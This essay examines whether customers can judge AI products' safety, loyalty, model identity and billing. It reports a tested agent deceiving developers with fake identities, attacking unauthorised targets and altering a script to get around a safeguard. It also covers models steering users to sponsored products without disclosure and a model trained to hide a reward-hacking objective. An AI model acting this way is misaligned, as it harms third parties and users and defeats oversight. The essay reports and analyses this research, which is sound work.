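Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission before attacking, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear which targets were allowed, Astra occasionally attacked others.

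AISI could detect this without 30,000 trials because it had set up a situation where the failure was likely. At a rate of 29.2 percent, nine runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one attack. A customer who uses the model to write reports may never create such a situation, and even if she did, she would need to read the agent's records carefully to notice an attack on somebody else.

The 29.2 percent rate applies to AISI's test, not to customers' tasks in general. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, programs meant to detect and block this kind of activity, and tested the model on security work, where the opportunity to attack arises more often than in most jobs. If one customer task in 1,000 offered a similar opportunity and the safeguards missed one attack in 100, the rate would be about 3 attacks per million tasks. Models may also behave differently when they recognise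 a test, which AISI considered the main limitation of its results.

Astra, the newer model, did better than Sol in tests of other situations. OpenAI reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives figures from a simulation described in OpenAI's safety documentation. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, and Sol received 73. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a password-like credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a script to get around a safeguard.

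These findings can all be true, because a model may be safer than its predecessor in an office but more dangerous in a security test. It is therefore hard to say which model is safer for a customer without knowing what she will use it for.

The figures also show that customers learn little about a model's safety from ordinary use. Assuming both models did the same number of tasks, Astra misbehaved seriously about once in 1,600 tasks and Sol about once in 740. If customers gave their model 600 tasks in a month and noticed every instance of serious misbehaviour, 69 percent of Astra's customers and 45 percent of Sol's would still see none, so a customer who saw none could easily have either model.

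Specialists can also miss failures as they happen. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs of an earlier cyber evaluation, agents had gone beyond the limits of the test, in some cases contacting real people with malicious files. Scientific American reports that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but had no purpose-built system for monitoring the evaluation in real time. AISI reconstructed the events afterwards from its records. A customer could do the same only if she had full records and the skill to interpret them.

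### Harm to strangers

Better information would help customers avoid systems that are likely to harm them, but would do less for people harmed by someone else's system. The Medicare portal's operators had not bought the agent that broke into it, and the developers in AISI's simulation were not Astra's customers. Both groups were in the same position as the people Arrow's unvaccinated patient might infect.

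For the customer discussed earlier, halving the failure rate was worth 15 a month. Suppose each failure also costs strangers 5,000, so the safer system saves them 150 a month. If it costs her 40 a month more than the ordinary one, she will not buy it for her own benefit, even if she knows all these figures. Yet the total benefit is 165 a month, about four times the extra cost. She would choose the safer system only if she gave strangers' losses at least a sixth of the weight she gives her own.

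Some customers care enough about strangers to choose a safer system, but others want a system because it will help them do harm. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, but that protection varied between companies. A fraudster who learned which company's safeguards were weakest could choose that company's system. Publishing safety comparisons might therefore help dangerous buyers as well as careful ones.

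A legitimate customer may even be paying for the ability to cause harm. In a later AISI test, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the newer model's typical run cost $168, less than half as much as the older one's. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders. A security firm could use this skill to find weaknesses in its clients' systems and would reasonably prefer the cheaper and more capable model. The same skill makes the model more dangerous to everyone else if safeguards fail.

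Businesses have some selfish reasons to protect strangers. If a company's agent attacks someone else's computers, the company may face an investigation, a lawsuit or the loss of its own customers. But this happens only if somebody discovers the attack and traces it to the company. The Australian government's systems did not detect the Medicare breach, and the government learned of it from OpenAI.

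## Can customers tell whose interests an AI serves?

An AI system can answer accurately, harm nobody and still favour someone other than its user. Suppose a runner asks an assistant to recommend shoes, and a shoe company pays the assistant's provider for each resulting sale. If the company's shoe suits her best, a loyal assistant and a disloyal one will both recommend it. Her interests conflict with the provider's only when another shoe would suit her better, so she may learn nothing about the assistant's loyalty from most of its answers.

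Even when interests conflict, each biased answer can be easy to defend. The sponsored shoe may be a good one, and everything the assistant writes about it may be true. The bias appears only over many answers. If a loyal assistant would recommend the company's shoes to 50 percent of its users and a disloyal one recommends them to 60 percent, a tester would need about 200 recommendations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The runner gets one recommendation and never sees what a loyal assistant would have told her.

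Researchers can test whether sponsorship influences an assistant's recommendations by choosing the sponsors at random. If the assistant then recommends sponsored products more often than chance, the sponsorship must be the reason, because nothing else separates those products from the rest. Customers cannot run this test, because they don't decide who pays the provider.

### Shopping with a paid adviser

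In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. A random fifth of the books they saw were sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running one of five leading models.

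The table also gives a detection score. Participants who reported bias named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

| Version | Participants | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% |
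| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot told to hide what it was doing | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference until the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. With those instructions, it moved about a third of all participants to a sponsored book, but only 22.3 percent reported any bias. That fell to 14.6 percent when the chatbot hid its purpose. Some of these reports were probably guesses because, judging by the scores, roughly one participant in ten reported bias even when the chatbot described every book neutrally.

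Switching to another model would not have helped, because the five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar. Between 30.3 and 38.7 percent kept it, depending on the version, and the differences were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction, since people who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the dollar more often. But most people in every version took the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so few of them can have cared much which book they got.

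The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasive versions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Most people therefore kept a book they had been steered towards. They may have been right to, because the sponsored books came from the same search results as the others and probably suited them about as well, but a sponsor with a worse product would do more harm.

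The chatbots rarely made claims that the catalogue showed to be false. They wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one, and they described the unsponsored books flatly or added caveats. Playing down the unsponsored books predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored one did, but the researchers did not vary these tactics, so they cannot be sure that the tactics caused the choices. A customer who checked every sentence would have found little evidence of the bias, because it lay mostly in what the chatbots left out.

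This may also explain why the labels had so little effect. The fall from 61.2 to 55.5 percent was not statistically significant, and people who had seen the labels reconsidered their books as often as people who had not. Readers can see from a label which book is sponsored, but not that the lukewarm description of the book beside it is part of the promotion. Buyers in Erlei's experimental market did respond when they could see an AI seller's objective, but they could switch sellers. These readers had only one adviser, so all they could do was give its advice less weight.

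### A flight at twice the price

A biased choice between two novels may cost the reader nothing. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on a choice where bias would clearly cost the customer money. Each model acted as a booking assistant and had to recommend one of two flights. Its system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, encouraged it to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the other.

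Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. Newer models may behave differently, but if customers could see gaps this large, they would have good reason to prefer one assistant to another.

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64 percent on average) than to those who seemed poor (49 percent). This is arguably considerate, since a wealthy traveller can better afford the extra cost, but it makes one customer's experience an unreliable guide to another's. A student who tested an assistant and found it fair could mislead a surgeon who relied on her review.

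In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight that was not sponsored. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but when the models brought up the alternative, they left out the sponsorship about 65 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had favoured the cheaper flight more than most, left it out 98 percent of the time. A customer who sees an assistant recommend the cheaper product therefore can't assume that it will also tell her when a product is sponsored.

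A provider may not be able to make an assistant loyal to customers just by instructing it to be. When told to act only in the customer's interest, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90 percent of the time.

The researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves, so these results show how models respond when a company asks them to favour a sponsor, but don't show that any particular company gives such instructions.

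### Does asking for a table rescue the buyer?

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test on ten models that anyone can download and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They also tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a sentence to their request.

| What the user added | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
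|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request, for a table, cut sponsored recommendations about 47-fold in the open models. The exact starting rate is uncertain because an AI model had to classify the replies. GPT-4o counted 47 percent of the open models' original replies as sponsored recommendations, while two other models counted 65 and 71 percent. By all three counts, asking for a table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations.

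The paper's title overstates the table's role. Users who asked for a table also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and in the open models that instruction alone achieved almost the same result. Maier and colleagues did not test a request for a table followed by an open recommendation.

Telling the model to pick the cheapest flight works because it leaves the model little to decide. The user has replaced "Which flight is best for me?", which calls for judgement, with a question that has a checkable answer. In effect, she has turned a credence attribute into a search attribute. She does not need to suspect the assistant to do this, since many thrifty travellers would ask for the cheapest flight anyway.

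A user who doesn't know what rule to give is worse off, because she can only ask the assistant to be independent. With that instruction, the open models still recommended the sponsored flight in a fifth of trials, and in two of the ten models it did not reduce the rate at all. People often consult an adviser because they can't state what they need as a rule. A reader who wants a novel she will love can't rank the options by a single measure, and neither can a patient choosing between treatments with different risks.

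The table also helped because the models were given both flights and the tests gave them no reason to leave one out. A real assistant might search thousands of flights and put six in a table. If it omitted the cheapest, the table would look just as neutral. For flights, the customer can catch the omission by checking a price-comparison website, but few other kinds of advice have an equivalent.

Protection that depends on users making a particular request also does little for the average user if few people make that request. If one user in ten had asked for the table, the open models would still have recommended the sponsored flight about 42 percent of the time. About half of all users would have to ask for the table to halve the original rate.

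Some of the people most at risk are unlikely to recognise whose interests an AI serves. In a further test, users described financial trouble to an assistant whose instructions promoted payday lenders, which make small loans at very high cost. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted these loans in all 200 conversations, and the open models did in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues doubt that someone in financial distress can shop around. Even if she asked for a table of lenders, she would not learn from it that she might do better not to borrow.

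### OpenAI's promise about advertising

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with American adults who used the free version or Go, its cheapest subscription. In its announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026, last updated in August), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that they will be labelled and appear separately from the answer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

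OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), it now reaches 89 countries and had revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August.

Users can check the promise about labels by looking at the screen, but to check the promise about influence they would have to compare the answer they received with the one ChatGPT would have given if nobody had paid for advertising. They can't make that comparison, so the promise about influence is a credence claim. Even if a user finds ChatGPT's advice on mattresses sensible, they can't tell whether a mattress company's money influenced it, because the advice could be sensible either way.

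OpenAI says it selects ChatGPT's ads in a system that runs separately from the one that writes replies, EconoTimes reports. The ad system uses its own language model to infer from the conversation what the user may want to buy, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. If this description is right, an advertiser cannot directly change the words of an answer.

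But customers also have to take the description on trust, and it covers only what happens when ChatGPT writes a reply. A company could keep the two systems apart and still train its model towards answers that bring in more advertising revenue, for example by keeping conversations on things to buy. Nothing suggests that OpenAI does this, but customers could not rule it out by reading the answers.

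OpenAI also reports that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. This would be true if the answers were independent, but it could equally be true if they were biased and users hadn't noticed, just as most people in the book experiment didn't.

Outsiders have begun to collect evidence. SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, recorded the answers, cited sources and ads that ChatGPT produced for 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States for its study *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*. Search Engine Land reports, apparently from the same data, that ChatGPT named the advertiser's brand in 4.44 percent of answers and cited the advertiser as a source for 3.63 percent of ads. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes a study that found the ads clearly separated from the answers.

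These findings fit OpenAI's promise and make crude favouritism unlikely. An assistant that sold places in its answers would surely name its advertisers more than once in 23 answers. But the figures can't rule out a smaller effect, because they don't show how often ChatGPT would have named the same brands if they had not advertised. If it would have named them in 3 percent of answers, then 4.44 percent is an increase of almost half, but if it would have named them in 5 percent, then 4.44 percent is a slight decrease.

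A better test would compare how often ChatGPT names a brand before and after the brand starts to advertise, alongside similar brands that never do. Researchers would need about 2,700 answers from each period to reliably detect a rise from 3 to 4.44 percent. This is feasible for a research group but not for a customer. The test would still miss influence that doesn't involve naming brands, such as a gentler tone towards a product with known faults.

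Software may help users spot advertising that a provider blends into an answer. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained programs to find ads that AI models had inserted into search answers. The larger programs remained mostly reliable when the researchers changed the style of the ads, but the small ones, which could run on an ordinary user's device, did not. Such detectors look for promotional text, so they would have more trouble with an assistant that promotes a product by describing its rivals in fewer words, and they cannot detect when an assistant leaves a product out entirely.

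Advertising may also reach users through outside tools, even if the model's provider keeps its promise and takes no money from advertisers. AI agents use these tools to search shops or look up prices, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines tools that include advertisements in their results. The agent reads the ad, and the customer sees only the agent's response.

Customers who dislike the ads can pay for Plus or a higher tier, which has none. This choice is informed because they can see the ads. OpenAI can learn from their subscriptions that people will pay to avoid ads, but it can learn little about how much they value independent answers, because customers cannot tell whether the paid answers are more independent than the free ones.

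### Loyalty to an owner or a government

People other than advertisers might also want to influence an AI system's answers. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* asks whether a model might slant its answer to a political question towards a party that had paid the company, or towards the views of the company's owners.

The second possibility came up in July 2025, a few days after Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4. Users who asked the model for its opinion on controversial subjects noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion first. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject before replying.

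Willison found nothing in Grok's system prompt that told it to do this. He suggested that the model treated Musk's views as relevant to its own because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI later gave a similar explanation and changed the model's instructions. The behaviour may therefore have been an accident, but that did not help users who wanted an independent opinion.

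People discovered that Grok was searching Musk's posts because it displayed its searches and a version of its reasoning. They could not have learned this from the one-word answer, since plenty of people who have never read Musk's posts would give the same answer. Removing the search does not settle the matter, because a model can absorb its owner's opinions in training and repeat them with no search for users to notice.

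In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported a possible case of an AI model's loyalty to a state. It asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, to write programs, and sometimes added irrelevant details that the Chinese government would consider politically sensitive. Without such details, 19 percent of the programs had serious security flaws. When CrowdStrike said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 percent.

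CrowdStrike suggested that training DeepSeek-R1 to follow Chinese rules on political speech might have had a side effect on the code it writes. It did not claim that anyone had told the model to sabotage these users. Its researchers tested the downloadable model instead of DeepSeek's own app, and their results may not apply to later versions. CrowdStrike also sells security services, so independent confirmation would be valuable. Others can attempt this because DeepSeek published the model for anyone to run.

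If the effect is real, a programmer in Tibet would be very unlikely to discover it. Nearly a fifth of the model's programs have serious flaws anyway, so a flaw in hers would not show that the model is disloyal. To distinguish a rate of 27.2 percent from one of 19 percent, she would need to request about 400 programs with the sensitive detail and another 400 without it, and have an expert inspect them all.

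### What auditors need to find a hidden objective

In all these cases, someone outside the company could find at least a sign of the problem in a model's output. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators published a study of a harder case, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue an objective its users didn't know about, then asked four teams of auditors to find it.

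The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers had taught the model that these programs had odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. The model then exploited those biases even where doing so made the answer worse for the user. It had also learned not to admit this when asked.

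Four teams had three days to find the model's objective, which they did not know beforehand. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and the data used to train it, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

Only the fourth team had restricted access, so another team might have succeeded by talking to the model if it had more skill or luck. But the fourth team were researchers who had set aside three days for the task and knew there was something to look for. An ordinary customer has the same access and no particular reason to suspect her assistant. If it suggested adding chocolate to a stew, she would probably think this was a matter of taste.

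In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent given the same auditing problem identified the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. The success rate rose to 42 percent when the researchers pooled the findings of many parallel investigations. The agents could examine the model's internal workings, which customers who buy access to a model normally cannot do.

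## Do customers get the model and the amount of work they pay for?

The auditors who searched for a hidden objective knew which model they were testing, but customers may not know which model they are using. They choose a model by name and pay its listed price, but the provider decides which model answers, and customers receive only text. Serving a different, usually cheaper, model than the one advertised is called model substitution.

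### Why answers do not identify a model

A customer who suspects substitution cannot prove it just by asking two services the same question and getting different replies. Models choose their words partly at random, so one model often gives two different answers to the same question. Honest providers also run the same model in different ways. They choose how random its wording should be (its "temperature"), discourage it from repeating words, add their own standing instructions, or store its numbers less precisely to save money ("quantization"). Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *API-TAIL* that providers usually do not document these choices, so a customer usually cannot rule them out as the cause of a difference.

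Similar results on one test do not prove that two models are the same. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download. GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61 percent on graduate-level science questions and Qwen scored 42.93 percent, but on competition mathematics they scored 14.44 and 3.33 percent. A customer who received Qwen instead of GPT-4o-mini and tried only the science questions would not have noticed the substitution.

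In April 2025, Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the available tests for detecting a substituted model were weak. Programs trained to recognise a model from its text did no better than chance when the substitute was a quantized version of the same model. Log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each piece of text, gave stronger evidence, but many services do not supply them. Outside auditors often have no better access than customers. They typically see a fixed interface and have to work out afterwards which model ran, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out.

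### Full and partial substitution

A provider can replace the advertised model on every request or only on some. If P is the pattern of answers the advertised model gives, R the pattern the substitute gives, and e the share of requests the provider diverts, customers receive the mixture

Q = (1 − e)P + eR.

The value of e is 0 for an honest service, 1 for full substitution, and between 0 and 1 for partial substitution. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) use this formula in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* and note that full or partial substitution can come from a configuration error or an attempt to cut costs, as well as from deceit.

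Suppose that the advertised model answers 80 percent of a customer's test questions correctly and the substitute 65 percent. She tests the suspect service and the official one with the same number of questions, n. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, she needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p and q are the two accuracies and 7.85 is the constant for those two error rates. With full substitution, p is 0.80 and q is 0.65, and n is about 135. With partial substitution the suspect service's accuracy falls by less, and the square in the denominator makes n grow quickly.

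| Share of requests diverted | Accuracy of the suspect service | Questions needed per service |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | 135 |
| 50% | 72.5% | 500 |
| 25% | 76.25% | 1,900 |
| 10% | 78.5% | 11,500 |

At 20 questions a day, she would need more than a year and a half to ask the number of questions in the last row, and she would have to know the right answer to every one. Meanwhile, a provider that diverts a tenth of its traffic cuts its computing costs by 9 percent if the substitute costs a tenth as much to run.

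### An audit of unofficial resellers

The most detailed evidence of substitution in a real market comes from resellers. OpenAI, Google and other developers do not sell access in every country, and some researchers find their prices too high. Unofficial services offer the same models without the restrictions, and often do not say how they obtain them. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of them.

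The team tested three of the services closely between September and December 2025, buying access to eight models from each, for a total of 24 endpoints. It asked each endpoint a fixed set of questions and compared the replies with those of known models, a technique called fingerprinting. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. One reseller charged the official price for GPT-5, but the answers looked most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

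The substitute was not always worse. One endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, and two sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of the two Gemini resellers charged about seven times the official price.

The largest loss of quality came from three resellers' endpoints that all passed the identity check. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, Google's own service for Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent correctly, while the resellers' versions averaged about 37 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut sharply to save money. If so, customers got the right model but too little work from it, which is undertreatment rather than substitution.

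One MedQA question described a woman in labour who was bleeding heavily and asked to leave a hospital that could not handle high-risk pregnancies. The correct answer was to treat her and transfer her after a written request. Google's service gave that answer in all three attempts, while every reseller's version answered each time that the hospital should transfer her only if the benefits outweighed the risks. A reader without medical or legal training could easily accept the resellers' answer.

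The 45.83 percent figure needs some caution because fingerprinting makes mistakes. When the team tested the method on services it had set up itself, 3 percent of honest cases raised a false alarm. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports false alarms from the same method on 5 of 16 honest endpoints. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce seven or eight false alarms, not far short of the 11 flagged in the audit. But Fang and colleagues were presenting a rival method. In the audit, the check correctly identified all eight models when they came from the official providers. That would happen only about one time in 20 if the false-alarm rate were as high as in *KBF*.

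Fingerprinting can also detect a difference but misidentify the substitute. The endpoints sold as GPT-5 whose fingerprints matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 in competition mathematics. A model as small as GLM-4-9B would probably have done far worse, so the endpoints may have been running another model.

These results cover three resellers, chosen partly for their popularity, and may not hold for the other 14. The audit used the official services as its standard of comparison, so it cannot show whether OpenAI or Google serve what they advertise. It does show that customers of some resellers could not rely on the product name.

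Across the 24 endpoints in the audit, a higher price relative to the official one did not predict a smaller loss of accuracy, though the sample is too small to rule out a connection. Fang and colleagues found a clearer pattern on seven platforms that each sold the same Claude models at two prices. The cheaper version of Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the official one on five of the seven platforms, and the more expensive version differed on one. A buyer may therefore learn more about quality by comparing prices within one reseller than across resellers.

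### How detection has improved

Cai and colleagues found in 2025 that a leading statistical method did no better than chance at detecting when a provider diverted 20 percent of requests to another model. Newer methods do better, partly because they look for individual answers that the advertised model would hardly ever give.

Suppose that half of a substitute's answers contain an oddity that almost never appears in the advertised model's answers. If a provider diverts a tenth of requests, about one answer in 20 will be odd. An auditor who sends 32 requests then has an 80 percent chance of seeing at least one. Her false alarm rate stays below 5 percent if the advertised model produces such an answer less than about once in 640 requests. The accuracy test needed 11,500 questions to detect the same rate of diversion.

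Zhang, Zhang and Qin find such oddities by asking models for random numbers. Models are bad at producing these, and each is biased in its own way, such as towards particular digits. For pairs of models whose biases differed enough, the number of requests needed roughly halved whenever the diverted share doubled, from about 64 at 5 percent to 8 at 40 percent. These figures come from a test of how well the method could rank honest and dishonest services. IRIS, the version meant for practical use, is more cautious and sends 80 requests.

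KBF, the method of Fang and colleagues, uses questions about obscure facts with numerical answers, at the edge of a model's knowledge. A model often repeats the same wrong number when asked again, while other models give different ones. The auditor can therefore compare the suspect service's answers with the official service's without knowing the correct ones. KBF caught all 155 full substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price class.

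*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, tests a service using ordinary requests. The auditor runs her own copy of the advertised model and uses it to calculate how likely that model would be to give each of the service's answers. An honest provider's unusual settings tend to make all the answers slightly more or less likely, so the method first adjusts for that overall shift. It then counts the answers that are still very unlikely and compares the count with those from honest providers.

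| Method | What the auditor needs | Partial substitution caught | False alarms in its developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBF (May 2026) | Access to the official service | 95% of cases, once 15 to 34% of requests went to a budget model | 0 of 16 honest endpoints |
| IRIS (July 2026) | Trusted access to the advertised model | 85% on average with 30% diverted, for 218 of 272 pairs of models | 1.7% |
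| API-TAIL (October 2026) | A copy of the advertised model | At least 69% with 10% diverted, in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints |

All three teams created the partial substitution themselves by mixing answers from different models, because they could not know what share a real provider was diverting. When a rival team, Fang and colleagues, tested IRIS, it gave false alarms on 4 of 16 honest endpoints (25 percent), far above the 1.7 percent its developers report. An independent team would have to compare the methods before anyone could say which is best.

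Substitution is hardest to detect when the substitute is closely related to the advertised model. Most of the 54 model pairs that IRIS could not handle reliably either were related or included a model whose output was too ordinary to recognise. When a tenth of requests went to the previous release of the same model, API-TAIL detected between 33 and 69 percent of cases in three settings and none in a fourth. Customers would probably care about this substitution, since many pay for a new release because it is better than the last one.

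A positive result does not show why a service differs. API-TAIL flagged one provider in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones, but that provider discloses that it adds its own instructions to the model. In a live test with IRIS, 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same open model gave measurably different answers, which Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute to quantization and differences in software. Two customers who buy a model by the same name from different providers may therefore get slightly different products, even if neither provider is committing fraud.

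Testing now costs little. An API-TAIL audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes up to eight minutes on a specialised processor. A KBF audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about 67 cents once the auditor has prepared the questions. A business could easily afford either, but it would need the skill to run the test and interpret a positive result.

API-TAIL also works only for models that anyone can download. For closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, the auditor must assume the official service is genuine, so she can catch a dishonest reseller but not a developer that substitutes another model on its own service. Proof from the hardware that ran the model could in principle reveal that substitution.

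### Why payment by the token rewards misreporting

A customer who gets the right model may still pay for more work than the model did. Most providers that charge by use set a fixed price per token and count the tokens themselves.

The same text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* gives the example of a model that answers a question about the world's oldest city with "Damascus", which it produces as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer would see the same word and pay twice as much, while the provider's cost would stay the same.

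At $10 per million tokens, the two extra tokens add 0.002 cents to the bill. But a provider that overstated every token count by 5 percent would overcharge a customer by $500 on a correct bill of $10,000, and the customer could not tell from the answers.

If a developer has published its method of splitting text into tokens, the customer can run it on the answer and check the count. But models sometimes split a word into tokens in an unusual way, so a mismatch does not prove that the provider lied. Providers could also disclose the probability the model assigned to each possible token, which would expose implausible splits. The paper finds that this makes misreporting harder but does not remove the incentive, and providers may not want to reveal so much about their models to competitors.

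Charging by the character does remove the incentive to misreport tokens. "Damascus" has eight letters however the provider splits it, so the bill is the same for two tokens as for four. The paper shows that only prices proportional to the number of characters have this effect. If "Dam" cost less than "D", "a" and "m" charged separately, a provider could gain by reporting it as three tokens. If it cost more, a provider whose model had produced the letters separately could gain by reporting them as one token.

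An honest provider could switch from charging per token to charging per character without lowering its average revenue. If its tokens average four characters, a price of $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters. The provider would earn less on short tokens and more on long ones, although each takes about the same amount of computing. Customers could then check their bills by counting characters in a word processor.

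Charging by the character would not stop a provider from making answers needlessly long or from serving a cheaper model. It also would not help with hidden reasoning, because the customer cannot see the characters to count them.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* shows that a provider could profit by misreporting tokens, but it presents no evidence that any provider does. Shopkeepers could also profit by giving too little change, and most do not. Unlike shoppers, who can count their change, customers of an AI service depend more on the provider's honesty and on anyone who can check its records.

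### When quality falls without an announcement

Official providers can also deliver less than they advertised, sometimes by accident. In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that answers had got worse. According to the company's report, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), it could not at first tell these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. As the complaints continued and became more frequent, Anthropic began an investigation in late August, which found three separate faults in the systems running its models.

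One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8 percent of requests. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic then increased the share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

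Anthropic's own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users noticed it anyway, which is good evidence that customers can detect some drops in quality without help.

The first fault was probably easier to notice because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some people therefore got a run of bad answers while others got none. If the fault had affected 0.8 percent of requests at random, someone making 20 requests a day would have met it about once every six days and might have blamed chance. Anyone can also spot stray Thai characters, and programmers who test their code soon find out when it fails.

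Users could not work out the cause, however, because the faults produced different symptoms at different rates and only Anthropic could examine the servers. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or the load on its servers. Its explanation may well be true, but customers have to take it on trust, because a fault and deliberate cost-cutting can produce the same answers.

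Automatic routing makes the cause of a poor answer even harder to identify. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. The next day, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the router had been out of order for part of launch day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. A user disappointed on launch day could not have known whether the new models were poor or the router had chosen the wrong one.

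Unlike many of the resellers' customers, the users who complained about Claude remembered how well the same service had worked a few weeks earlier. A researcher who has only used Gemini 2.5 Flash through a reseller has nothing to compare it with. If it gets most of her medical questions wrong, she may decide that Google's model is bad at medicine and buy a competitor's next time. Google would then lose the sale, although its own service answered more than four in five of those questions correctly.

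## Do expert buyers, rankings and reputation protect everyone else?

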